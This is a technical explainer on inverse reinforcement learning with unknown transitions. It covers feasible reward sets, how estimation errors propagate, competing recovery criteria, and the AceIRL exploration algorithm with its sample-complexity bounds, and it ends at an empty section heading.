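# Exploration strategies and regret bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments

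## The setting of an unknown reward in an unknown environment

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from how it acts. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a person writes down a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, a learner watches an expert, an agent that already does the task well, and looks for a reward function that would explain its behaviour. Stuart Russell set out the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the rewards that fit a given behaviour and proposed three algorithms for picking one. The approach is appealing partly because people dislike having to spell out their intentions and are much more comfortable showing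 what they think is the right way to act, as Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) point out in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

Most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the learner knows how the environment responds to actions. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) drops that assumption. Its learner must find out what its actions do by trying them, and how well it recovers the reward depends on what it tries.

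### The environment and the expert

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, and each episode begins in a state s₀. At step h the agent sees its state s, picks an action a, and moves to a new state s' with probability P(s'|s,a). These probabilities, called the transition model, depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means. Some papers also let them change from step to step, which gives H times as many probabilities to learn. A complete MDP also has a reward function r_h(s,a). The inverse problem leaves out this function, and theorists call what remains an MDP without reward.

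A policy π gives the probability π_h(a|s) of each action at each step and state. Together with the transition model it determines the visitation probabilities d_h(s,a), the chance that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. To compute them, start with all the probability on s₀ and push it forward one step at a time:

d_{h+1}(s') = Σ_{s,a} d_h(s,a) P(s'|s,a), and d_h(s,a) = d_h(s) π_h(a|s).

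The expected total reward of the policy is then Σ_h Σ_{s,a} d_h(s,a) r_h(s,a). The reward only weights the visitation probabilities d_h(s,a), so an error in the reward of a state that no policy is likely to reach barely changes the total.

Two further quantities do most of the work in the proofs. The value V_h(s) is the reward that a policy expects to collect from state s at step h until the end of the episode. The action value Q_h(s,a) is the same thing when the agent first takes a and only then follows the policy:

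Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s'), with V_{H+1} = 0.

The difference Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s) is the advantage of a. A policy is optimal when no action has a positive advantage in any state at any step, since then no single deviation would increase the expected return. If the learner knew both the reward and the transition model, it could find such a policy by working backwards from the last step, where the best action is the one with the highest reward.

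The expert follows a policy π^E that is optimal for some reward the learner never sees. A demonstration is one recorded episode of the expert's states and actions, and N is the number of demonstrations. Optimality is a strong assumption to make about a human. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) lists several weaker models, including an expert who chooses better actions more often but not always, and an expert whose shortfall from the optimum stays below a known threshold. Most of the theory still assumes an optimal expert.

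### Many rewards for one behaviour

The same behaviour fits many rewards. The zero reward fits any expert because it makes every policy optimal, as Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) note in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* Doubling a reward or adding the same constant to all of its entries does not change the best policy. More data does not resolve this ambiguity, because the reward stays undetermined even under perfect information about optimal behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observe in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), the same is true of the softer expert models.

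One response is to choose among the candidate rewards by a rule. Ng and Russell, for example, preferred the reward that most sharply separates the expert's policy from the others. Another response is to gather more evidence, such as demonstrations by the same expert in several environments or human comparisons between behaviours. In 2021 Metelli and co-authors proposed putting off the choice and recovering the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function under which the expert's policy is optimal in the given environment.

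The set has an explicit formula. A reward r is feasible exactly when there are functions V_h(s), free to take any sign, and A_h(s,a), never negative, with V_{H+1} = 0, such that for every state, action and step

r_h(s,a) = −A_h(s,a)·1{expert never takes a} + V_h(s) − Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s').

The symbol 1{…} equals one when the condition inside it holds (here, that the expert never takes a in state s at step h) and zero otherwise. V_h(s) is the expert's own value under r. A_h(s,a) is the amount the expert would lose by taking a once and then going back to its usual policy, so it is the advantage with its sign reversed and is unrelated to the A that counts actions. If the expert is optimal, then Q_h(s,a) equals V_h(s) for the actions it takes and V_h(s) − A_h(s,a) for those it avoids. By the equation for Q above, the reward is Q_h(s,a) minus the expected value of the next state. Substituting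 these values of Q_h(s,a) into that equation gives the formula.

That second line introduces P and is why the last term has a minus sign. Lindner and colleagues print a plus there, but the first line of their own proof subtracts the term, and Metelli and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues also have the minus. The wrong sign does not affect the error bound that Lindner and colleagues then derive, because they take the absolute value of each difference.

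A simplified version of an example from Lindner and colleagues, with invented values, shows what the transition model contributes. From the start, one path always leads to a carrot worth c. Another leads to a treasure worth t with probability p, and otherwise to nothing. Walking itself earns nothing, and the expert takes the path to the carrot. At the first step, the expert's value is c, the expected value of the other path is pt, and the reward for setting out on it is zero, so the formula gives 0 = −A + c − pt, or A = c − pt. Since A cannot be negative, the expert's choice establishes only that pt ≤ c. If the treasure path always succeeds, the treasure is worth no more than the carrot. If it succeeds one time in ten, the treasure may be worth up to ten times as much. A learner that never tests the treasure path cannot tell these cases apart, however often it watches the expert.

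A reward function has S·A·H entries. When the expert always takes a single action in each state, the formula contains S·H free values V and S·(A−1)·H non-negative losses, which also total S·A·H. Knowing the expert's policy completely therefore rules out rewards that would make some loss negative, but does not reduce the dimension of the set of possible rewards. An expert that takes several actions in a state reveals a little more, because those actions must have exactly equal value.

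Definitions differ on whether the expert must be optimal in every state. Zhao and colleagues, like Ng and Russell, require optimality even in states the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues require only that the expert's total reward from the start of the episode be the best possible. The second definition suits real demonstrations better, because they contain no evidence about what the expert would do in states it never reaches.

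### Simulator or forward interaction

There are two standard ways to learn P. With a simulator, also called a generative model, the learner can choose any state and action and receive a sample of the next state. With forward interaction, it can only run episodes, in which it starts at s₀, follows a policy it chooses, and observes the states that policy reaches. Lindner and colleagues consider a simulator unrealistic for most applications, so their learner uses forward interaction.

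Simulator access and forward interaction differ most where a state is hard to reach. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin et al., 2020) gives a toy MDP in which even the best policy for reaching one state gets there with probability one in a million. A simulator can sample that state as easily as any other, but forward interaction needs about a million episodes per visit. The paper shows that a learner that wants good policies in this same environment can ignore such states, since they hardly contribute to any policy's total reward. A learner that wants to recover the reward itself to within some error in every state cannot ignore them. Results for simulators can therefore guarantee accuracy in every state, while results for forward interaction have to weight the error in each state by how reachable that state is.

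Access to the expert varies too. In the setting of Lindner and colleagues, the learner sees an expert action in each state it visits, so exploring gives it information about both the expert and the environment. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, assume a fixed batch of demonstrations and use exploration only to learn the transitions, arguing that most applications look like that. Some learners cannot explore at all, because trying untested manoeuvres with a real helicopter or in traffic would be dangerous.

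### Why random exploration fails

The simplest way to explore is to act at random. Suppose the learner faces a chain of 20 steps with two actions at each step. One action advances to the next state and the other ends the episode, but the learner does not know which is which. Acting at random, it completes the chain with probability 1/2^20, or about once in a million episodes. With 50 steps, it does so about once in 10^15 episodes.

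A learner that remembers the results of its attempts does far better. It repeats the actions that it knows to work and guesses at the first step it has not solved. If the attempt ends there, it learns that the other action is right. It guesses wrong ten times on average and 20 times at worst. Osband and colleagues make the same comparison for a similar chain of length N in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), where undirected exploration takes 2^N expected episodes and a learner that directs its attempts takes at most N.

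Problems of this kind are called combination locks, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces them back at least to Koenig and Simmons. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its estimates of action values from the rewards it receives, fails on the paper's version. If the estimates start at zero and the only reward lies behind the lock, every update leaves them at zero, so they give the algorithm no guidance. In experiments by Moerland and colleagues, in *Efficient exploration with Double Uncertain Value Networks* (2017), a learner that took the action it estimated to be best, but deviated at random 5% of the time, never learned even the shortest chain. Methods that used their own uncertainty to guide exploration did learn, though they too struggled at length 100. The learner with random deviations performed reasonably well on a handful of standard control tasks. Random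 exploration is therefore often good enough, but when it fails, it fails by an exponential factor.

The same lesson applies to inverse reinforcement learning, except that the learner receives no reward even at the end of the chain and needs transition data from there instead. If the chain is the road to the treasure, which the expert declines to take, the demonstrations don't show which actions lead along it. Estimating a success probability at the last state to within roughly 0.1 would take about a hundred visits, and random play would need a hundred million episodes to make them.

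The usual remedy is optimism. The learner counts how often it has tried each action in each state, estimates the transition model from what followed, and then plans as if rarely tried actions were worth more than their estimated value. The amount it adds is called the optimism bonus. Foster and Rakhlin analyse one such algorithm, UCB-VI, in their monograph *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). Its bonus after n tries is 2√(log(2SAHK/δ)/n), where K is the number of episodes, δ is the probability of failure the user will tolerate, and rewards are scaled so that an episode pays at most 1. With probability at least 1−δ, a bonus of this size keeps the learner from ever underestimating the best value it could achieve. In each episode, the policy either does about as well as the learner estimated or falls short because it ran through poorly known actions,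 in which case their counts rise and their bonuses shrink. On the chain, the bonus makes the learner repeat the steps it has solved to reach the first one it has not. An inverse learner has no observed reward to add a bonus to, but it can explore based on uncertainty alone, as AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, does with its uncertainty about the reward.

### Two goals and two kinds of guarantee

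Some methods try to recover the reward, while others only try to perform as well as the expert. Returning a single feasible reward is useless for the first goal because the zero reward is always feasible, so methods with that goal estimate the whole set of feasible rewards. Lindner and colleagues require every feasible reward to have a close match in the estimated set, which they compare to recall, and every reward in the estimated set to have a close match among the feasible ones, which they compare to precision. Without the second condition, a learner could succeed by returning every possible reward.

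For the second goal, the learner outputs a policy. Its quality depends on the unknown reward, so theorists measure it by the imitation gap, the largest difference in expected return between expert and learner over a class of possible rewards. A policy is easier to use than a set of rewards but transfers less well to other environments. If somebody repairs the treasure path so that it always succeeds, "take the path to the carrot" may become a bad policy. The feasible set from the old environment allows t to be anywhere up to ten times c, which shows that either path could now be better.

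Guarantees come in two forms. The first, sample complexity, is the number of samples or episodes sufficient for an error of at most ε with probability at least 1−δ. Simulator results usually count single transitions and forward results usually count episodes of H transitions each, so a comparison that ignores the difference can be off by a factor of H. Only the error of the final answer counts, however poorly the learner performs during learning.

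Regret in ordinary reinforcement learning is the sum, over K episodes, of the gap between the best policy's expected reward and that of the policy the learner ran. For UCB-VI it is Õ(HS√(AK)), where Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. A regret bound also gives a sample complexity. If one of the K policies is picked at random, its expected gap is the regret divided by K, here about HS√(A/K), which drops below ε once K exceeds roughly H²S²A/ε².

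The reverse conversion, from a guarantee of finding an ε-good policy to a regret bound, works less well. A learner that stops exploring once it has an ε-good policy may lose ε in every later episode, in which case its regret grows linearly with the number of episodes K. Regret is also defined relative to a reward, which the inverse learner does not have. Work on online apprenticeship learning therefore defines regret as the learner's total shortfall under whichever single reward in a class makes that total largest.

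## How errors about the environment become errors about the reward

The formula for the feasible rewards contains the transition model and the expert's policy, which a learner in an unknown environment must estimate. The learner estimates P(s'|s,a) as the fraction of its tries of action a in state s that led to s', and the expert's policy as the fraction of times it saw the expert choose each action in each state. Substituting these estimates, P̂ and π̂^E, into the formula gives an estimated feasible set. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) traced the error in this set to the errors in the two estimates, for problems that run indefinitely with discounted rewards. Lindner and colleagues extended the result to episodes of H steps.

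### Matching each reward with an estimated one

Take any true feasible reward r. The formula expresses it through some V and A. Keep that V and A, replace P and π^E by their estimates, and call the result r̂. It belongs to the estimated feasible set, because the formula produces a feasible reward from any V and any non-negative A. Subtracting one from the other, V_h(s) cancels, and what remains gives the bound

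|r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)| ≤ A_h(s,a)·|1{π^E_h(a|s)=0} − 1{π̂^E_h(a|s)=0}| + |Σ_{s'} (P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)) V_{h+1}(s')|.

The first term comes from mistakes about the expert and the second from mistakes about the environment.

The carrot and the treasure also give an example of the second term. Suppose the treasure is worth 10, on a path that succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leads to nothing, and the carrot is worth 5.5. The expert takes the carrot, so V is 5.5 at the start. The treasure path is worth 5, so A is 0.5, and the formula gives a reward of 5.5 − 0.5 − 5 = 0 for setting out on it. If the learner estimates the success probability as 0.6, it gets 5.5 − 0.5 − 6 = −1 instead. An error of 0.1 in the probability of reaching a state worth 10 has lowered the reward by 1, which offsets the estimated model's overestimate of the path's value.

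The effect of a mistake on the reward depends on how much the possible next states differ in value. If failing on the path led to something worth 8, the same mistake would shift the reward by only 0.1 × (10 − 8) = 0.2, and if both outcomes were worth 10, the reward would not shift. The bound in Lindner and colleagues' theorem is looser because it takes the absolute value of each term inside the sum, which gives 1.8 in the first case and 2 in the second.

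Their version of the policy term has a worse problem. It multiplies A by the difference between the true and estimated probabilities of the action, |π^E − π̂^E|, which is right only if the expert always takes a single action in each state. Suppose the expert takes some action one time in a hundred and the learner hasn't seen it yet. The probabilities differ by only 0.01, but the formula treats the action as one the expert avoids and subtracts all of A. Metelli and colleagues (2023) state the term as above and point out that it matters only whether the expert ever plays an action, not how often. A rare expert action can take a long time to show up, so Zhao and colleagues generally assume a minimum probability for every action the expert uses, unless the learner can ask directly whether an action is one of the expert's.

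If the learner never observes one of the expert's actions in a state, the estimated set is too large. The true set requires that action to be exactly as good as the others the expert takes there, while the estimated set requires only that it be no better. Observing the expert more often in that state corrects the error.

How large can these errors get? If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, then V and A at step h are at most (H−h)·R_max, counting steps from 0. An average of n samples typically misses the true mean by something of order 1/√n, and Hoeffding's inequality turns this into a bound that fails with a chosen small probability. Lindner and colleagues add up the two parts and get the confidence width

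C_h(s,a) = (H−h)·R_max·min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), with ℓ = log(24SAHn²/δ),

where n counts the visits to that state, action and step. The width shrinks slowly. With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, it takes about 190 visits before C says anything more than that rewards are bounded, and about 26,600 before it falls to a tenth of its starting value.

Metelli and colleagues found that the matched reward r̂ can leave the range allowed for rewards. In their example, a reward between −1 and 1 in a ten-step problem is matched to one that reaches 10 at the first step, because the estimated transitions are the reverse of the true ones. To fix this, they divide V and A by 1 + e, where e is the largest error in any entry. This brings r̂ back into range without changing which policies are optimal. The distance between the two rewards is then at most 2e/(1 + e), so the fix at most doubles the error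 bound.

The matching also depends on r̂ having a separate entry for every state, action and step, which lets it offset an error in P̂ wherever it occurs. People often prefer simpler rewards that depend only on the state, and Metelli and colleagues show that the result fails for those. Suppose the expert always takes an action that leads to state X with probability 0.501 and to state Y otherwise, while the alternative leads to each with probability 0.5. The expert's choice implies that X is worth at least as much as Y. If the learner estimates 0.499 instead of 0.501, it concludes that Y is worth at least as much as X. When X is really worth 1 and Y is worth −1, every reward in the estimated set is off by at least 1 at X or Y, however close the true and estimated probabilities are on either side of 0.5.

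Choosing the wrong action loses only 0.002 in the environment where the learner made the mistake, but it loses 2 in another environment where the agent can walk straight to X or Y. Metelli and colleagues find the same sudden jumps for rewards that must be the same at every step, and for rewards under which the expert's action must win by a fixed margin. They conclude that estimating the transitions and reading off the set is the wrong way to learn such rewards, not that the rewards are unlearnable.

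### Why errors at hard-to-reach states matter little

An error in the reward does harm only if it changes what an agent does. Write V^π(r) for the total reward that policy π expects from the start of an episode. Let π* be optimal for the true reward r and π̂ be optimal for r̂, in the same environment. Lindner and colleagues use the following value-difference lemma:

V^{π*}(r) − V^{π̂}(r) ≤ Σ_h Σ_{s,a} (d^{π*}_h(s,a) − d^{π̂}_h(s,a))·(r_h(s,a) − r̂_h(s,a)).

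The left side is the total reward the agent loses by optimising r̂ instead of r. The proof goes from π* to π̂ in three steps. First, replacing r by r̂ while keeping π* changes the total by the reward errors weighted by the visitation probabilities of π*. Second, replacing π* by π̂ while keeping r̂ cannot lower the total, since π̂ is the best policy for r̂. Third, going back from r̂ to r while keeping π̂ brings in the same errors weighted by the visitation probabilities of π̂.

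In a state that no policy reaches more than once in a million episodes, a reward error of 10 causes a loss of at most 10 × 0.000001 = 0.00001. An error of 1 at the start of the episode can cause a loss of 1 if only one of the two policies being compared takes the affected action. If both take it equally often, the error cancels. To find a good policy here, a learner should therefore look for errors that are both large and easy to encounter.

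The lemma assumes that the agent plans with the true transitions. A learner without a simulator usually has to plan with P̂ too, which adds a second error because the learner misjudges where its policies will take it. Visitation probabilities also weight this error, so mistakes about rarely visited states still have little effect.

None of this guarantees that a learned reward will work in a new environment, because a state that was nearly unreachable before may lie on every route there.

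### What counts as recovering the reward

With a simulator, it is natural to require accuracy everywhere. Metelli and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by their largest difference at any state, action and step. They compare two sets of rewards by the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. They also consider two looser measures, the largest difference between the optimal action values and the largest loss, from any starting state, of a policy that is optimal for the wrong reward. If the reward is accurate to ε, the optimal action values differ by at most Hε and the loss is at most 2Hε, because an error can recur at each of H steps and the loss depends on the values of two policies, both of which the error can affect. In a 20-step problem, a policy that is optimal for a reward accurate to 0.01 in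 every entry is therefore within 0.4 of the best.

Forward interaction cannot guarantee accuracy in every state, so Lindner and colleagues measure error only from the start of the episode. Their recall condition is that for every true feasible reward r, there is a reward r̂ in the estimated set such that any policy optimal for r̂ in the estimated environment loses at most ε under r in the true environment. Their precision condition is that for every r̂ in the estimated set, there is a true feasible r for which the same bound holds.

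Zhao and colleagues pair the rewards differently. They treat the formula as a reward mapping, a function that turns each choice of V and A into a reward. The true mapping uses P and π^E, and a learner outputs an estimated mapping. They compare the two rewards that come from the same V and A, rather than matching each reward with whichever one is closest. For a policy π, the distance between the rewards is the average gap between the values they assign to π, over the states that π visits, at the step where this average is largest. The distance between mappings is the worst case over all V and A and, in the strongest version, over all policies as well. An unreachable state has weight zero, so forward interaction can meet this criterion. Because the criterion holds for every V and A, it also covers the unknown pair that gives the expert's true reward.

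### A wrong environment with a perfect score

In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues show that the criterion of Lindner and colleagues can equal 0 when the estimated environment is completely wrong. In their construction, every action in every state leads to state 1, but in the estimated model every action leads to state 2. Episodes start in state 1, and both the expert and the estimate of the expert always take the first action. Let V be 1 in state 1 and 0 elsewhere at every step, and let A be 0.

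With two steps, both mappings give a reward of 1 in state 1 at the second step, because there is no next state. At the first step, the true reward is 1 − 1 = 0, because the next state is state 1, which has value 1. The estimated reward is 1 − 0 = 1, because the estimated model leads to state 2, which has value 0. In the true environment, an episode therefore earns 1 under the true reward and 2 under the estimated one, so the distance of Zhao and colleagues is at least 1. (Their proof places this gap at the second step, but in a two-step problem it occurs at the first.) With H steps, the same construction gives a gap of H − 1.

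The other criterion is still 0. When the estimated expert policy is correct, rewards built from the same V and A have the same optimal policies, each in its own environment, because in both cases the optimal actions are those the expert takes and those with A equal to zero. So r̂ has the same optimal policies as r, as long as the agent plans with the wrong transition model P̂ used to construct r̂. This holds for any P̂, so a learner that knew the expert's policy could make up a transition model, never explore, and satisfy the criterion. Limiting the size of rewards would not prevent this, because scaling and shifting r̂ into the permitted range does not change its optimal policies.

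How much this error matters depends on what the reward is for. In the construction itself it causes no loss, since all actions do the same thing and every policy is optimal under both rewards. The error is also harmless if the agent only ever uses r̂ together with P̂. It becomes a problem when someone plans with r̂ and better knowledge of the environment, which is the usual reason for wanting a reward. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) evaluates rewards for this use, scoring each by the worst loss it causes across a set of different dynamics.

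The agent suffers a real loss if the learner estimates the treasure path's success probability as 0.4 when it is still 0.5. The reward for setting out becomes 5.5 − 0.5 − 4 = 1 instead of 0. In the estimated environment the path is worth 1 + 4 = 5, less than the carrot's 5.5, so the agent rightly takes the carrot, and the criterion of Lindner and colleagues is 0. In the true environment the agent expects 1 + 5 = 6 from the path and sets out, but the path is really worth 5, so it loses 0.5 compared with the carrot. The earlier estimate of 0.6 was equally far off but caused no loss, because it made the reward too low (−1), so the path looked worth 4 and the agent took the carrot.

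This is why Zhao and colleagues want an estimated reward that never exceeds the true one. Suppose r̂ ≤ r everywhere, and that the two rewards give the best policy π* values within ε of each other. Let π̂ be a policy within ε' of optimal for r̂. Then

V^{π̂}(r) ≥ V^{π̂}(r̂) ≥ V^{π*}(r̂) − ε' ≥ V^{π*}(r) − ε − ε'.

The first inequality holds because r is at least r̂, the second because π̂ is nearly optimal for r̂, and the third by the assumed accuracy. So π̂ loses at most ε + ε'. The estimate has to be accurate only along one good policy and may be far too low elsewhere. Without the condition r̂ ≤ r, the first inequality can fail, as it did on the treasure path, where the estimated reward was exactly right along the carrot route and the agent still went wrong. If the estimate is accurate along every policy, this condition is unnecessary, and the value-difference lemma limits the loss to 2ε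 + ε'.

To keep the estimate low, the learner subtracts at least the largest possible error from each estimated reward. In the example, subtracting 1 for the uncertain path brings the estimate of 1 back to 0, and the agent takes the carrot. This is the opposite of the optimism bonus, which is added during exploration, whereas the subtraction is used when the learner has to act on the data it already has. The lowered reward may no longer make the expert exactly optimal. Zhao and colleagues build this correction into an algorithm that first explores without any reward, and they prove that it satisfies their own criterion and that of Lindner and colleagues.

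The counterexample is a bigger problem for AceIRL's criterion than for the algorithm itself. An algorithm could meet the criterion without exploring, but AceIRL's proofs go further than the criterion requires and bound the reward and transition errors along every policy the agent might follow.

### The baseline with a simulator

Lindner and colleagues analyse a learner with a simulator, which gives a baseline for how many samples the problem needs without exploration. The learner spreads its samples evenly over all combinations of state, action and step, and each sample returns a next state and an expert action. It stops when H times the largest confidence width is at most ε/2. By the value-difference lemma, the loss is at most 2H times the largest width, and hence at most ε.

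The count follows from the width. The condition 2H²R_max√(2ℓ/n) ≤ ε/2 requires n ≥ 32H⁴R_max²ℓ/ε² samples of each combination, and there are S·A·H combinations, so the total is

Õ(H⁵R_max²SA/ε²).

Two of the five factors of H come from the size of V, which can reach H·R_max and is squared in the bound. Two more come from errors adding up over H steps. The fifth arises because the reward may differ from step to step, and Lindner and colleagues remove it when the reward is the same at every step. The proof applies the value-difference lemma as if the agent planned with the true transitions, although under the criterion it plans with the estimated ones. Their later proof for AceIRL accounts for that difference, which makes the bound larger by a constant factor.

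With 20 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, rewards up to 1 and a tolerated loss of 1, the bound requires about 12 billion samples. In the simulated Four Paths environment, the uniform learner brought its loss below 40% of the gap between the best and worst policies after about 1,900 samples. The bound is therefore much more useful for comparing algorithms and showing how the number of samples needed grows than for planning an experiment.

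The bound also leaves out a factor of S. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a value function V fixed in advance, whereas the criterion covers every feasible reward and therefore every V. Metelli and colleagues note that the earlier analyses had in effect compared the sets using one reference pair of rewards, and Zhao and colleagues give the same explanation for the missing S. Metelli and colleagues prove that estimating every entry of every reward between −1 and 1 to accuracy ε requires, in the worst case, on the order of H³SA(log(1/δ) + S)/ε² samples when the transitions change from step to step, and that uniform sampling achieves this up to logarithmic factors. Accuracy ε/(2H) guarantees a policy loss of at most ε, but it raises the dependence on H back to H⁵, now with the extra S.

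With a simulator, no strategy does essentially better than even sampling in the worst case, and the number of samples needed to recover the whole set of compatible rewards can grow as S²A, for S states and A actions. With a thousand states, the extra factor of S can multiply the number of samples by up to a thousand. Lazzati and colleagues observed in 2024 that no existing algorithm for recovering the whole set could handle large state spaces, which is one reason to test single rewards instead.

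## Exploring where the reward estimate is most uncertain

A learner that must start each episode at s₀ cannot sample evenly, because it only gets data about the states its policies reach. AceIRL, the algorithm of Lindner and colleagues, uses the confidence widths to choose those policies. In the simpler version, AceIRL Greedy, the learner finds the policy that would visit states with the largest total width before each episode. It runs that policy, updates the widths, and repeats until the total is small.

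### What the learner records

At each of the H steps of an episode, the learner sees which action the expert would take in the current state and which state its own action leads to. The learner can take a different action, and if it always copied the expert, it would learn nothing about where other actions lead.

The transition estimate P̂(s'|s,a) pools the learner's samples of taking a in s across all steps, since Lindner and colleagues assume that the transition model is the same at every step of an episode. The expert's policy may change from step to step, so the learner estimates it separately for each. Their printed formula for the policy estimate divides the number of times the learner took a in s by the number of visits to s, which would estimate the learner's own policy. It should count the expert's actions, which Metelli and colleagues track with a separate counter.

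The confidence width, C_h(s,a) = (H−h)·R_max·min(1, 2√(2ℓ/n)), shrinks as n grows, where n is the number of times the learner has tried a in s at step h. If ℓ is 10, the width stays at its maximum, (H−h)·R_max, for the first 80 tries, then falls to half the maximum at 320 tries and a tenth at 8,000. In practice ℓ grows slowly with n. In the earlier example with 20 states, ℓ was between 23 and 33, so the width began to shrink at about 190 tries and reached a tenth of its maximum at about 26,600.

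The width overstates the uncertainty about transitions because it counts only the tries at step h. After 1,000 tries at each of ten steps, P̂ is estimated from 10,000 tries, but each width is as large as if there had been only 1,000. When transitions are the same at every step, Metelli and colleagues pool the counts in their bound as well as in the estimate, and need fewer samples by a factor of H.

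### Adding up the widths

A wide interval matters only if some policy is likely to reach it. AceIRL Greedy therefore adds up the widths along possible routes, working backwards from the end of the episode. With steps numbered from 0 and E_H = 0, it computes

E_h(s,a) = min( (H−h)·R_max, C_h(s,a) + Σ_{s'} P̂(s'|s,a) max_{a'} E_{h+1}(s',a') ).

This is the width of a plus the largest total width the learner can expect to accumulate afterwards if P̂ is correct. The minimum keeps the sum from exceeding the largest total reward available in the remaining steps. In every state, the exploration policy takes the action with the largest E.

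Suppose that episodes have three steps, R_max is 1, ℓ is 10, and the learner has taken the carrot path and the treasure path 8,000 times each. The carrot path always works and offers no further choices, so its widths are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.6. The treasure path succeeds half the time. At the treasure there is a second action the learner has never tried, so E is at its maximum there, which is 2 with two steps left. The 4,000 failures led to a dead end whose remaining widths add up to 0.42. The total for the treasure path is 0.3 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 1.51, so the learner takes it and tries the new action if it reaches the treasure. It will go back about 160 times or more, because it reaches the treasure only half the time and the width does not begin to shrink until the action has had 80 tries.

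If the treasure path succeeded only one time in a hundred, the untried action would add 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, bringing the path's total to 0.62. That is barely more than the carrot's 0.6, and the learner would soon value the carrot as highly.

Apart from the minimum, the recursion is the usual equation for the action values of the best policy, with P̂ as the transition model and the width C as the reward. Any reinforcement learning solver can therefore find the exploration policy. In a small environment, this takes one backward pass with about S²AH multiplications, or 16,000 for 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps.

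E depends on P̂ and the visit counts, but not on the expert's actions, so AceIRL Greedy would explore the same way if the expert recommended the treasure instead of the carrot. It uses the expert's actions only afterwards, to work out which rewards are feasible. Lindner and colleagues call it "essentially analogous" to Reward-free UCRL, which Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020) designed in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* for learners with no expert.

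When the learner has no data, every E is at its maximum and all actions tie. The minimum in the recursion can prolong this tie. As long as the states that follow are still unexplored, E_0 drops below its maximum only when C_0 is smaller than R_max, which takes more than 8ℓH² tries. With 20 steps and ℓ at 10, that is 32,000. Until then, E_0 is the same for an action the learner has never tried as for one it has tried 30,000 times. Removing the minimum leaves a larger but still valid bound, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that their algorithm did better in practice without the minimum.

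### When to stop

AceIRL Greedy stops when

4·max_a E_0(s₀,a) ≤ ε.

The factor of 4 arises because the learner's estimates have two kinds of error, and each can arise twice. For any fixed policy, replacing P by P̂ changes the expected total reward by at most E_0, and so does replacing a feasible reward r by its match r̂. In both cases the error at each step is at most C, and the recursion adds up these errors along the worst possible route.

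Now let π* be the best policy for r in the true environment, and π̂ the best policy for r̂ in the estimated one. The loss from using π̂ instead of π* follows from five changes:

1. Keep π* and r, and replace P by P̂. The total falls by at most E_0.
2. Replace r by r̂. It falls by at most E_0 again.
3. Replace π* by π̂. It cannot fall, because π̂ is the best policy for r̂ and P̂.
4. Go back from r̂ to r, which costs at most E_0.
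5. Go back from P̂ to P, which costs at most E_0.

So π̂ loses at most 4E_0 under the true reward, and the stopping rule makes this at most ε. The argument works for either a true feasible reward or an estimated one as the starting point, so it covers both the recall and precision conditions.

In the carrot and treasure example, E_0 is 1.51 and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 6.05. This bound is uninformative because the loss over three steps can't exceed 3. If the treasure path's total also fell to 0.6, the bound would still be 2.4. To guarantee a loss of at most 0.3, the learner needs widths one eighth as wide as the carrot's, which takes 64 times as many visits, or 512,000 on each path, even with ℓ held at 10.

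### Why it stops in time

The number of episodes is bounded because the learner continues only while an episode can still pass through a large total confidence width, and each such episode reduces that width.

The proof first replaces P̂ with P in the recursion, which requires counting each width twice. E_0 is therefore at most twice the expected total width along the next episode. If the learner has not stopped, E_0 is more than ε/4, so this expected total is more than ε/8.

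This cannot go on for long. After n visits a width is of order H·R_max·√(ℓ/n), and adding this up over the first n visits gives something of order H·R_max·√(ℓn). In T episodes the learner makes T visits at each step, shared among S·A pairs of state and action. The sum is largest when they all get the same number, T/(SA), and it is then of order H·R_max·√(ℓSAT). Over H steps that makes H²·R_max·√(ℓSAT). The total must also be at least Tε/8, so

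T = Õ(H⁴R_max²SA/ε²).

The learner may visit a place more or less often than its policies would on average. To account for this, Lindner and colleagues use a lemma from Kaufmann and colleagues, under which the actual count is, with high probability, at least half the expected count minus a logarithmic term.

T counts episodes. Each episode contains H transitions, so the number of samples is Õ(H⁵R_max²SA/ε²), the same as for the simulator baseline. Having to travel to states does not increase the number of samples the learner needs, because a state that is hard to reach adds little to E_0. The baseline samples such states as often as any other. This sample count assumes that the learner recomputes its policy after every episode.

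The two bounds match only in their growth rate. The Õ notation omits constants, which can be much larger for exploration. In the similar proof by Kaufmann and colleagues, the constant in front of the number of episodes is about 839, compared with 32 for the baseline.

### The missing factor of S

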